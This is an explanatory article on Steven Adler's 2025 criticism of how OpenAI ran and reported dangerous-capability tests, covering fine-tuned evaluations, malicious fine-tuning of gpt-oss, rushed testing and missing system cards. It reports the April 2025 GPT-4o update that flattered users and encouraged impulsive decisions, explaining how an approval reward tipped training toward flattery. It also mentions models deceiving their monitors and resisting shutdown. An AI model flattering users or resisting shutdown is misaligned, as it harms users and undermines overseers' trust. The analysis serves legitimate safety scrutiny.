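# Steven Adler's 2025 critiques of OpenAI's safety testing

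## Steven Adler and the promises he examined

In 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly asked whether the company was running and reporting the safety tests it had said it would. He focused on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 with a second version in April 2025, set out which of these tests the company would run and what it would do about the results. Adler compared the policy with the reports OpenAI released with its models, and published much of the comparison in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*.

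Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 staff. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he divided his time there into four parts. He began with product safety, which meant working out what customers could use the models for; the company had no content policy when he arrived. He then led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before its training ended until the first approvals for early use. After that he moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the work on dangerous-capability evaluations. Finally, he worked on AI agents and on "AGI readiness", meaning what the world would need in place if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

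Adler's work on evaluations is the main reason to take his later criticism seriously. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he writes that his team built tests of whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most language-model tests of the period were multiple-choice quizzes, and that his team tried to replace them with longer, interactive ones. In a test called "function deduction", a model had to work out a hidden mathematical output by trying numbers, so graders could check the answer without judging the method.

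Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025), and announced it on X on 27 January 2025. His announcement was more about the race between AI developers than about testing. "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," he wrote, as quoted in Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025). Alignment is the work of keeping an AI system to human goals and values. He called the race "a very risky gamble" and argued that even a lab that wanted to be careful would face rivals who cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. His later interest in testing follows fairly directly from that argument, since careful testing takes time and a company in a race has little of it.

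Adler knows how people build these tests and where the tests tend to go wrong, but he has no inside knowledge of what OpenAI did in 2025, because he had already left. In his central post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued from "publicly available reports" and concluded only that it was "not clear" that OpenAI was following through. His view was also limited while he was at OpenAI, because he worked on the Preparedness Framework from the governance team and never belonged to the Preparedness team, which was responsible for running it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes another, unnamed former employee who found safety procedures so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Adler is also not a specialist in the statistics of OpenAI's bioweapons studies. He told his interviewer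 that he had seen public criticism of the tests OpenAI used but couldn't judge which method was right.

Adler is not a neutral party. He was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that its nonprofit should keep control of the company. But he readily gives OpenAI credit. In the same post where he questions its follow-through, he calls its testing plan "truly laudable and great" and says no other company had promised as much.

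### What testers do to a model

Much of the dispute is about how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Adler described a small example to The Cognitive Revolution. GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, would fail a task because it got the brackets wrong when writing JSON, a strict text format that programs use to exchange data, even though it might well have been able to do the task itself.

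Elicitation is what testers do to get past errors like that one and see the most a model can do. They might write a short program that checks the brackets and returns the text to the model for another try. Software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts is called scaffolding. Testers might also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on selected data, here many examples of correct JSON, until it stops making the mistake. Because a model changes during training, every result applies to a particular checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training. A checkpoint from March may fail at something that the version customers get in May does easily.

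If a model has a dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes it seem safer than it is. An attacker can add the bracket-checker that the testers left out, and as Adler put it, "it's just not that hard". He also complained that companies very rarely publish enough about their scaffolding for an outsider to tell how much difference it made.

### The first version of the framework

Both versions of the Preparedness Framework follow the same basic sequence, though the details changed considerably. OpenAI picks a category of risk, tests the model, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards if the model has crossed it, presents the case to an internal committee, decides whether to release the model, and publishes an account of the tests.

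OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical. For biological weapons, "low" meant a model was no more useful than a textbook or a search engine. A "medium" model gave experts real help. A "high" model could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, create a threat, or enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. "Critical" included a model that could help anyone, even without training, make a known weapon.

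OpenAI promised to grade each model's risk twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. A model graded high without safeguards could therefore still be released if the safeguards lowered its grade to medium.

OpenAI set an unusually concrete timetable for testing. It wrote that it would run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute measures how much goes into training a model, counting better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a developer tests at each doubling, a model whose effective compute grows to 32 times its starting level goes through five rounds, since $2^5 = 32$. OpenAI also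 promised to test copies fine-tuned for the particular misuse being evaluated, a commitment it later narrowed.

### The second version, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It moved nuclear and radiological risks, and the parts of "model autonomy" other than self-improvement, to "research categories", which it studies without the same obligations. The company also dropped the "low" and "medium" grades, saying they had played no operational part in its work, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent.

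Here is how a new model passes through the process, taking biology as the example.

1. OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It sets the thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a person with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human.
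3. Testers run automated "scalable evaluations", each with a score that OpenAI has picked beforehand as a warning sign. The biological ones cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include troubleshooting in the laboratory. For these tests OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators, check whether the automated tests measure the right thing.
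4. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. This is a committee of OpenAI staff, whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. Scores inform the finding, but the group uses its judgment as well.
5. If the model has reached High, staff compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could still come about, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and how much risk is left. A safeguard may be training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, or limiting access to people OpenAI trusts.
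6. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the plan. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can make it without the group. The board of directors, which has a safety and security committee to oversee the process, can reverse it.
7. OpenAI releases the model and publishes what it tested, what it found in each category and why it went ahead. It normally does this in a system card, the report on safety tests that accompanies a model. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary from the same day, the company promised to keep publishing these findings "with each frontier model release".

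The rule is stricter for Critical models, which require safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet specified any that would be good enough, so it promised to halt further development if a model reached that level.

Outsiders can see the last of these steps but almost nothing of the others, and OpenAI may redact or summarize what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. This limited access was the basic difficulty with everything Adler tried to check.

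The new version also gave Adler less to check against, because it dropped the doubling rule. Under that rule, someone who knew a model's effective compute could count the rounds of testing due. OpenAI now tests any new release that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. It also tests a checkpoint during development if its own forecasts justify it, so nobody can calculate the number of rounds due in the same way. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It said it would announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and do this only if it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

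The AI Lab Watch newsletter's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better", with a more sensible structure and much more on the risk of models acting against their developers. The reviewer still thought it inadequate. OpenAI had generally not stated how sure it needed to be that a safeguard worked, and without that, the reviewer wrote, the document "isn't much of a commitment". Adler's complaint is different, but such vagueness makes it harder to settle, because a company can keep a loosely worded promise in many ways.

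### Three ways to fall short of a voluntary promise

These promises were voluntary in 2025. When version 2 came out, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also that he was glad to see an update that "wasn't strictly required", as Fortune (2025) reported. The following month he told The Cognitive Revolution that AI companies often fail to keep their voluntary commitments and might not publicize these failures. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, took effect only in January 2026.

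A developer can fall short of such a promise by not running a test, by running it and not reporting it, or by withdrawing the promise. These failures require quite different evidence, though people tend to treat them as the same.

When a system card has no result for a test, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the test or ran it without reporting the result. Skipping it is more serious, because then even OpenAI's own staff didn't know what they were releasing. Adler wrote of the specialized tests that "evidence of their follow-through is limited", which is compatible with either possibility, and he was right not to claim more based on public reports alone.

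It is much easier to establish that OpenAI withdrew a promise, because anyone can compare the two versions. OpenAI announced several of its changes in a change log at the back of version 2, including the removal of persuasion and the lower priority for yearly safety drills, which were rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency. The log omits the end of the doubling rule and a change in the wording on outside checks. In 2023 OpenAI said that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it said that it would bring them in to test a model's capabilities if it thought a release warranted deeper testing, "when available and feasible".

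OpenAI had a fair reason to rethink its promise to test on a schedule tied to compute. It said that it was now releasing improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. That reason would have been more convincing if OpenAI had said openly that it had dropped the old schedule.

### Adler's posts on testing, spring and summer 2025

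Titles and dates follow the *Clear-Eyed AI* archive, except for the first post, which predates the archive's entries from April onward.

- Early 2025, before 4 April: *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, on whether OpenAI tests versions specially trained for a dangerous task.
- 4 April: *AI companies should monitor their internal AI use*, on watching for deception by models that help secure the very systems they run on.
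- 16 April: *A "minimum testing period" for frontier AI*, on stopping companies from gaining ground by rushing their safety tests.
- 30 April: *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, on setting minimum safety practices for every developer.
- 8 May: *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, on OpenAI's lack of tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the truth or their interests.
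- 29 May: *Are we ready for a "DeepSeek for bioweapons"?*, on the prospect that many developers will soon offer models able to help build biological weapons.
- 11 June: *Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?*, on the danger of a model with a survival instinct.

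## Did OpenAI test specially trained versions of its models?

OpenAI promised in its first Preparedness Framework to test copies of its models that it had specially trained to be good at something dangerous. Adler's central criticism was that there was little sign it was doing so. He made the case in early 2025 in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. In April, OpenAI narrowed the promise considerably.

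### Why an ordinary test can understate the danger

In task-specific fine-tuning, testers train an in-house copy of a model on a particular task before testing it on that task. A general-purpose model gets very little training in a task such as spotting the mistake in a virology protocol, so testing the finished model on faulty protocols measures how well a generalist does. Someone who wanted to make a weapon, and who could train the model further, might first train it on thousands of faulty protocols.

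Removing a model's refusals is a different and much smaller step. It stops testers from mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it doesn't teach the model anything about viruses.

The company wants to know whether a determined attacker could get a model to reach the threshold score that counts as dangerous. A score below that threshold in the company's own test doesn't settle this, because an attacker might get a higher score from the same model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the threshold is 70, the model scores 55 in the ordinary test, and a copy trained for the task scores 75. The model would pass the ordinary test even though an attacker could train it to exceed the threshold.

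Fine-tuning brings $s$ closer to $C$. A company could also leave a margin $b$ and treat the model as dangerous whenever $s + b \ge T$. In his AI Lab Watch review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman wanted such a "safety buffer" and complained that the second version of the framework didn't mention one. Adding a margin takes much less work than fine-tuning, but someone still has to decide how big it should be, and the best way to find out is probably to fine-tune a few models and see how much they improve.

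OpenAI understood the problem in 2023. In one of the example scenarios in version 1 of its Preparedness Framework, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting. That discovery alone leads the team to update its forecast, which now has cybersecurity risk reaching "critical" within six months.

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Adler cross-posted his piece, objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of its release, because people keep building better scaffolding for it afterwards. Adler mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have versions specialized for some field in-house and don't seem to test even those. The commenter was right that a fine-tuned copy gives a better estimate of $C$ but not a guaranteed ceiling, which is a reason to add a margin to the fine-tuned score rather than skip the fine-tuning.

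### What OpenAI promised and what it reported

In version 1, OpenAI said it would test both ordinary models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, to find the "worst known case". This promise was in the instructions for grading a model without safeguards, and OpenAI used that grade to decide how tightly to guard the model against theft. That makes sense, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can fine-tune it as much as they like.

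Adler thought all the leading developers should test this way, so his criticism of OpenAI also applied to rivals that had promised less. For companies unwilling or unable to go that far, he wrote, there were "many middle-ground improvements".

Adler described some cheap improvements to testing in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. His team at OpenAI had kept each test separate from what it called "solvers", the strategies a model uses to tackle the test, so that testers could try a stronger strategy without rebuilding everything. He also wanted companies to share their tests and set-ups. He said he would be surprised to learn that Toyota, Honda and Ford had each built their own crash-test dummies from scratch and were reporting slightly different things.

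The best evidence of what OpenAI had done comes from an April 2025 Financial Times article by Cristina Criddle, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. The article was mainly about shrinking testing times, but it also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned models for these tests "only in a limited way", using an older, less capable model instead of its most advanced ones. OpenAI had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after the same fine-tuning.

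OpenAI did test those newer models in other ways. The *o1 system card*, which covers the early versions o1-preview and o1-mini, describes safety evaluations, work by outside testers and evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. The *o3-mini system card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group recommended a "medium" grade for the model before safeguards. OpenAI said it had also published findings for GPT-4o, Operator, deep research and GPT-4.5.

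The "medium" grade for o3-mini shows why the missing scores matter. Under version 1 of the policy, a grade before safeguards was supposed to draw on tests of specially trained copies of the model. A reader of the policy and the system card could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had tried to make o3-mini more dangerous through training and had failed. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI had never reported such an attempt.

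Fine-tuning an older model doesn't show what an attacker could do with o1 or o3-mini. Those models belonged to a new family that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI wrote that this could increase "potential risks that stem from heightened intelligence".

Stein-Perlman quoted the 2023 promise and wrote that OpenAI "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part". Adler had been more cautious, and the system cards alone don't support a stronger claim than his. The newspaper's report that OpenAI chose the older model instead of the newer ones gives Stein-Perlman's claim some support, but "ignored" is a bit too strong because OpenAI did at least some fine-tuning.

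Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, was more surprised by how long the gap had lasted than by the gap itself. Commenting on Adler's post, he recalled telling colleagues in 2022, when they were starting this kind of testing, that it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He wrote that everyone had agreed and said they would get there eventually. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and was recalling a conversation from almost three years earlier, so his account doesn't independently confirm what OpenAI did in 2024. It does suggest that the people who designed the tests never considered fine-tuning optional.

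### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI came closest to replying to Adler in the Financial Times article that quoted him. The company said there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning. It was confident that its methods were the best it could manage, and said its reports made them transparent.

The first point has some merit. Someone has to choose the training data, decide how long to train, and judge whether a poor result means that the model is harmless or that the training was bad. Such tests are also expensive. People familiar with them told the newspaper that they required outside experts, purpose-built data sets, engineers and computing power. These difficulties would have been a decent reason for OpenAI to promise less in 2023, or to announce that the work was proving harder than it expected.

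The reply doesn't answer Adler's question of whether OpenAI had done the tests. "If it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know," he told the paper. The claim about transparency is the weakest part of the reply. If OpenAI had fine-tuned o1 to help with bioweapons, it should have included the results in its reports. Otherwise, a sentence saying it hadn't done so would have been enough.

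### What changed on 15 April 2025

OpenAI published Version 2 of the framework a few days later. It said that tests should approximate what the attacker it had in mind could get out of the model, and that testers should tailor their methods to the attacker's likely access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". ("Weights" are a model's trained parameters.) Nothing else in the passage on testing methods is about fine-tuning.

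Adler objected at once. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported his complaint that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, the change behind his remark about "quietly reducing" commitments. He was right in substance, but OpenAI did list "enabling finetuning", along with releasing weights, among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework. So if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service, the policy may call for new tests, and matching the attacker's access would suggest testing fine-tuned versions, though OpenAI didn't say so explicitly. OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of models that people can use but not retrain, which is how it first released o1 and most of its leading models.

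Similarly, according to a footnote, if OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes from that model will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. The tests in version 1 would have measured whether specialized training produces such a jump.

The word "quietly" is also accurate. The change log has an entry on elicitation, but it describes the change as "more detail" about OpenAI's approach and says the company will consider a range of techniques. A reader would think that OpenAI had added something. OpenAI's public summary, issued the same day, doesn't mention fine-tuned test models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI policies at length, warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

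The new rule is still defensible. Someone who can only type questions into ChatGPT can't retrain the model behind it, so a score from a retrained copy may exaggerate the danger that person poses. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of version 2, liked the idea of giving testers whatever advantages a real attacker would have. He drew a consequence that OpenAI's critics and defenders could both accept. Under this approach, a company can call a model safe only under specific conditions, such as particular safeguards and scaffolding and no access to fine-tuning, and it has to test again when any of them changes.

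The main problem with this defence is that someone could steal a model and retrain it. OpenAI uses its High threshold to decide how well it must protect a model's parameters, as well as what safeguards the public version needs. If OpenAI tests a model on the assumption that nobody can retrain it, finds it below High, and therefore applies weaker security, the model becomes easier to steal and the assumption is more likely to be wrong. Version 1 avoided this circularity by grading the worst case first.

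Mowshowitz also credited OpenAI with being clear that version 2 bound it to very little, which he thought was "much better than pretending to make commitments with no intention of keeping them". Dropping a promise is more honest than leaving it in place and not keeping it, but OpenAI deserves less of that credit because its list of changes didn't mention that it had dropped this one.

### gpt-oss: the test done properly

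In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. This was the one case where version 2 clearly called for testing fine-tuned models, and OpenAI did so. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

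*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's use of "malicious fine-tuning". The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then ran the dangerous-capability evaluations on the resulting model.

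The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues found that it might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models, but that it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reported that some existing open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b hadn't reached High even after training with OpenAI's own tools, which are better than those most attackers would have.

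This is good evidence about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compare a version of gpt-oss that they trained to be as harmful as possible with a version of o3 for which they describe no such training. If o3 as tested is below High, and the worst version of gpt-oss is below that, then gpt-oss is below High too. But the comparison doesn't show whether the worst version of o3 would be below High, so Adler's criticism of the o1 testing applies to o3 in roughly the same way.

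METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. According to METR (2025), OpenAI first sent METR and other reviewers an early draft with preliminary results from o4-mini, so it had also tried malicious fine-tuning on a closed model. This makes the lack of an agreed recipe a less convincing long-term reason for not testing other closed models the same way.

OpenAI limited METR to recommending improvements to elicitation and additional tests in its review. The recommendations had to bear on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The experiments covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing it was a good idea. The threat model also excluded some cases, such as a biology start-up extensively retraining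 the model for its own research and then publishing the new weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

The most instructive recommendations from outside reviewers concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It seemed especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked OpenAI to check the test more carefully and to train the model on material that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it, and reran all the models. It also added training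 data made up of protocols in which o3 had planted mistakes. Without that addition, OpenAI would have called the experiment a worst case while training the model on less relevant material. Outside reviewers improved the test within a few weeks, and probably no one would have done so if OpenAI had kept it to itself.

OpenAI did much less to meet the last of METR's urgent requests, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It first answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning scores it had fixed in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. In the notation above, OpenAI had worked hard to bring $s$ closer to $C$ but declined to disclose $T$. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not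 how far either model was from the threshold for High.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says that its conclusions didn't change during the approval process, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one.

### The rules in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document's chapter on risk assessment lists automated tests, expert testers and costly outside evaluations, but doesn't mention specially trained test copies. As in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI accepts that a one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them.

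OpenAI has changed how it handles that. It now says that it applies "appropriate safety margins", and that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This is close to the buffer that Stein-Perlman had asked for. It also somewhat weakens Adler's criticism, at least for the High threshold, because if OpenAI already guards a model as though it were High, testing a fine-tuned version to confirm that rating changes little.

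The Critical threshold is different because OpenAI has promised to halt development there. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused some training, was keeping its largest planned run on hold, and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A company gives up little by assuming the worst when that means adding safeguards, but a great deal when it means stopping work. It therefore has much more reason at the Critical level to find out what a model can really do, though it also has much more to lose from the result.

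## Tests that were shortened, unreported or missing

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times article that quoted Adler on fine-tuning appeared on 11 April 2025 and drew mostly on other sources. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Some testers of o3, which was about to launch, had less than a week. One current tester told the Financial Times, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

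The people who described this testing were closer to it than Adler was, but they were anonymous, so readers can't judge what they had seen or what grievances they had.

OpenAI didn't deny that testing had become quicker. It told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

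Six months is probably too generous a yardstick for safety testing, because some of the delay before GPT-4's release may well have gone to questions that no safety test could answer. Adler, who led GPT-4's deployment, told The Cognitive Revolution that there was a "pretty big schism" among staff over what they were worried about. Some wanted to know whether people could use GPT-4 to do harm. Others feared that releasing it would start a race between companies, a concern that more testing of the model wouldn't have settled. OpenAI also commissioned a panel of expert forecasters to predict how the public would react to a splashy launch or a quiet one.

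Even so, automation is only a partial answer. Automated tests are fast because someone has already decided what to look for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with less than a week is unlikely to make such a discovery. OpenAI's own policy, published four days after the article, also included slower "deep dives".

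Adler published a post on minimum testing periods five days after the article and returned to the subject that September. In an episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed why companies skimp on safety work. Adler said careful testing might take longer than the few days companies then allowed between having a system ready and releasing it. He suggested a norm of waiting "at least a few weeks" because some worthwhile tests take that long to run.

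### Which version did the testers see?

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints and kept improving the model before release. An unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also covered the dispute.

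The two statements are compatible. A company can make a small change to a model after testing it, and whether the change is small enough depends on how it affects the model's dangerous abilities. A little extra training in how to format answers would hardly matter if a checkpoint had scored far below the threshold for biological weapons, but it might matter a good deal if the checkpoint had scored just below it, especially if the model had been failing for trivial reasons such as misplaced brackets.

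OpenAI asked the public to trust its claim that the versions were "basically identical", when it could have settled the matter by rerunning its tests on the final version and publishing both sets of scores. It also told the newspaper that automation had made testing much quicker. If so, a second round would have taken little time.

Outside testers can't entirely avoid working on early versions. In a later account of its work with external testers, OpenAI wrote that it had given them early checkpoints, and that those testing for cybersecurity and biology risks had received models both with and without safety measures. The sooner outsiders get a model, the longer they have to study it, but the more it may change afterwards. When the whole process lasts a week, they benefit little from either early or late access. A sensible compromise would be to run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and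 repeat the quick ones at the end.

### Late and missing reports

On 15 April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released its GPT-4.1 models the day before without a system card. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a separate system card. TechCrunch also pointed to deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web at length and writes up what it finds. OpenAI had launched it on 2 February but did not publish its system card until 25 February.

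TechCrunch contrasted these decisions with OpenAI's earlier statements. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the company called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, it said they gave valuable insight into a model's risks.

Adler was again commenting on a complaint made mainly by others. He told TechCrunch that system cards were "the AI industry's main tool for transparency" about safety testing, but that the norms were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish. He didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise over GPT-4.1, and it is hard to show that it did. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which came out the same day as the article, OpenAI promised to publish findings for each "frontier" release, but it decides which releases count as frontier.

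GPT-4.1 was a substantial update. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems, it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in May, Heidecke argued that it offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. This argument is reasonable, because a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one that OpenAI has tested and found acceptable. But OpenAI published o3's system card on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 came out, so the first developers to use GPT-4.1 could not consult it.

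Deep research is the more serious case, although OpenAI did eventually publish the report, about three weeks after paying customers began using the tool. In it, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests suggested its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Crossing that threshold would have put them in the "high" category. Even if OpenAI had finished every test before the launch, outsiders learned the results too late to influence the decision.

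The gap in safety reporting was wider for updates to existing models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", and that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. ChatGPT's users got a model that behaved differently under the same name, without a new safety report. One of those updates went badly wrong ten days after the TechCrunch article.

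### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Fortune reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

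This was a failure by OpenAI's own standards, though it fell outside the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harms. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes the sentence "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Adler also told Fortune (2025) that the behavior went against the company's stated goals.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but didn't say what testing it had done before the release. OpenAI was much franker in the second, published on 2 May.

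According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Each signal scores responses on a quality such as correctness or how much users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more common. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

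A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose training combines a primary score $P$ and a user-approval score $U$ into a single reward:

$$R = wP + (1-w)U$$

An honest reply scores $P = 0.8$ and $U = 0.5$, while a flattering one scores $P = 0.5$ and $U = 0.9$. With $w = 0.7$, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two tie at $w = 4/7$, or about 0.57. Below that, training favors flattery, even though nobody has added a reward for it and the approval data may be useful in other ways. OpenAI's early assessment similarly found that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have pushed the model into flattery.

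OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. That isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI hadn't been measuring sycophancy before its launches. Adler told Frazier in another context that "quite a lot of untruth can hide" in a claim that there is no evidence for something, particularly when the people making it have little incentive to look.

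### What the tests missed

OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways. Results from automated tests of its abilities and behavior looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but had used the results more to track progress than to block a release.

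Sycophancy got through this system easily because the user isn't malicious and is often the person who gets hurt. A/B tests that rely on approval also tend to favor flattery, because people enjoy it. OpenAI admitted that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. This is the best-established of the gaps that Adler wrote about, because OpenAI confirmed that the test was missing from its release process, not just unreported.

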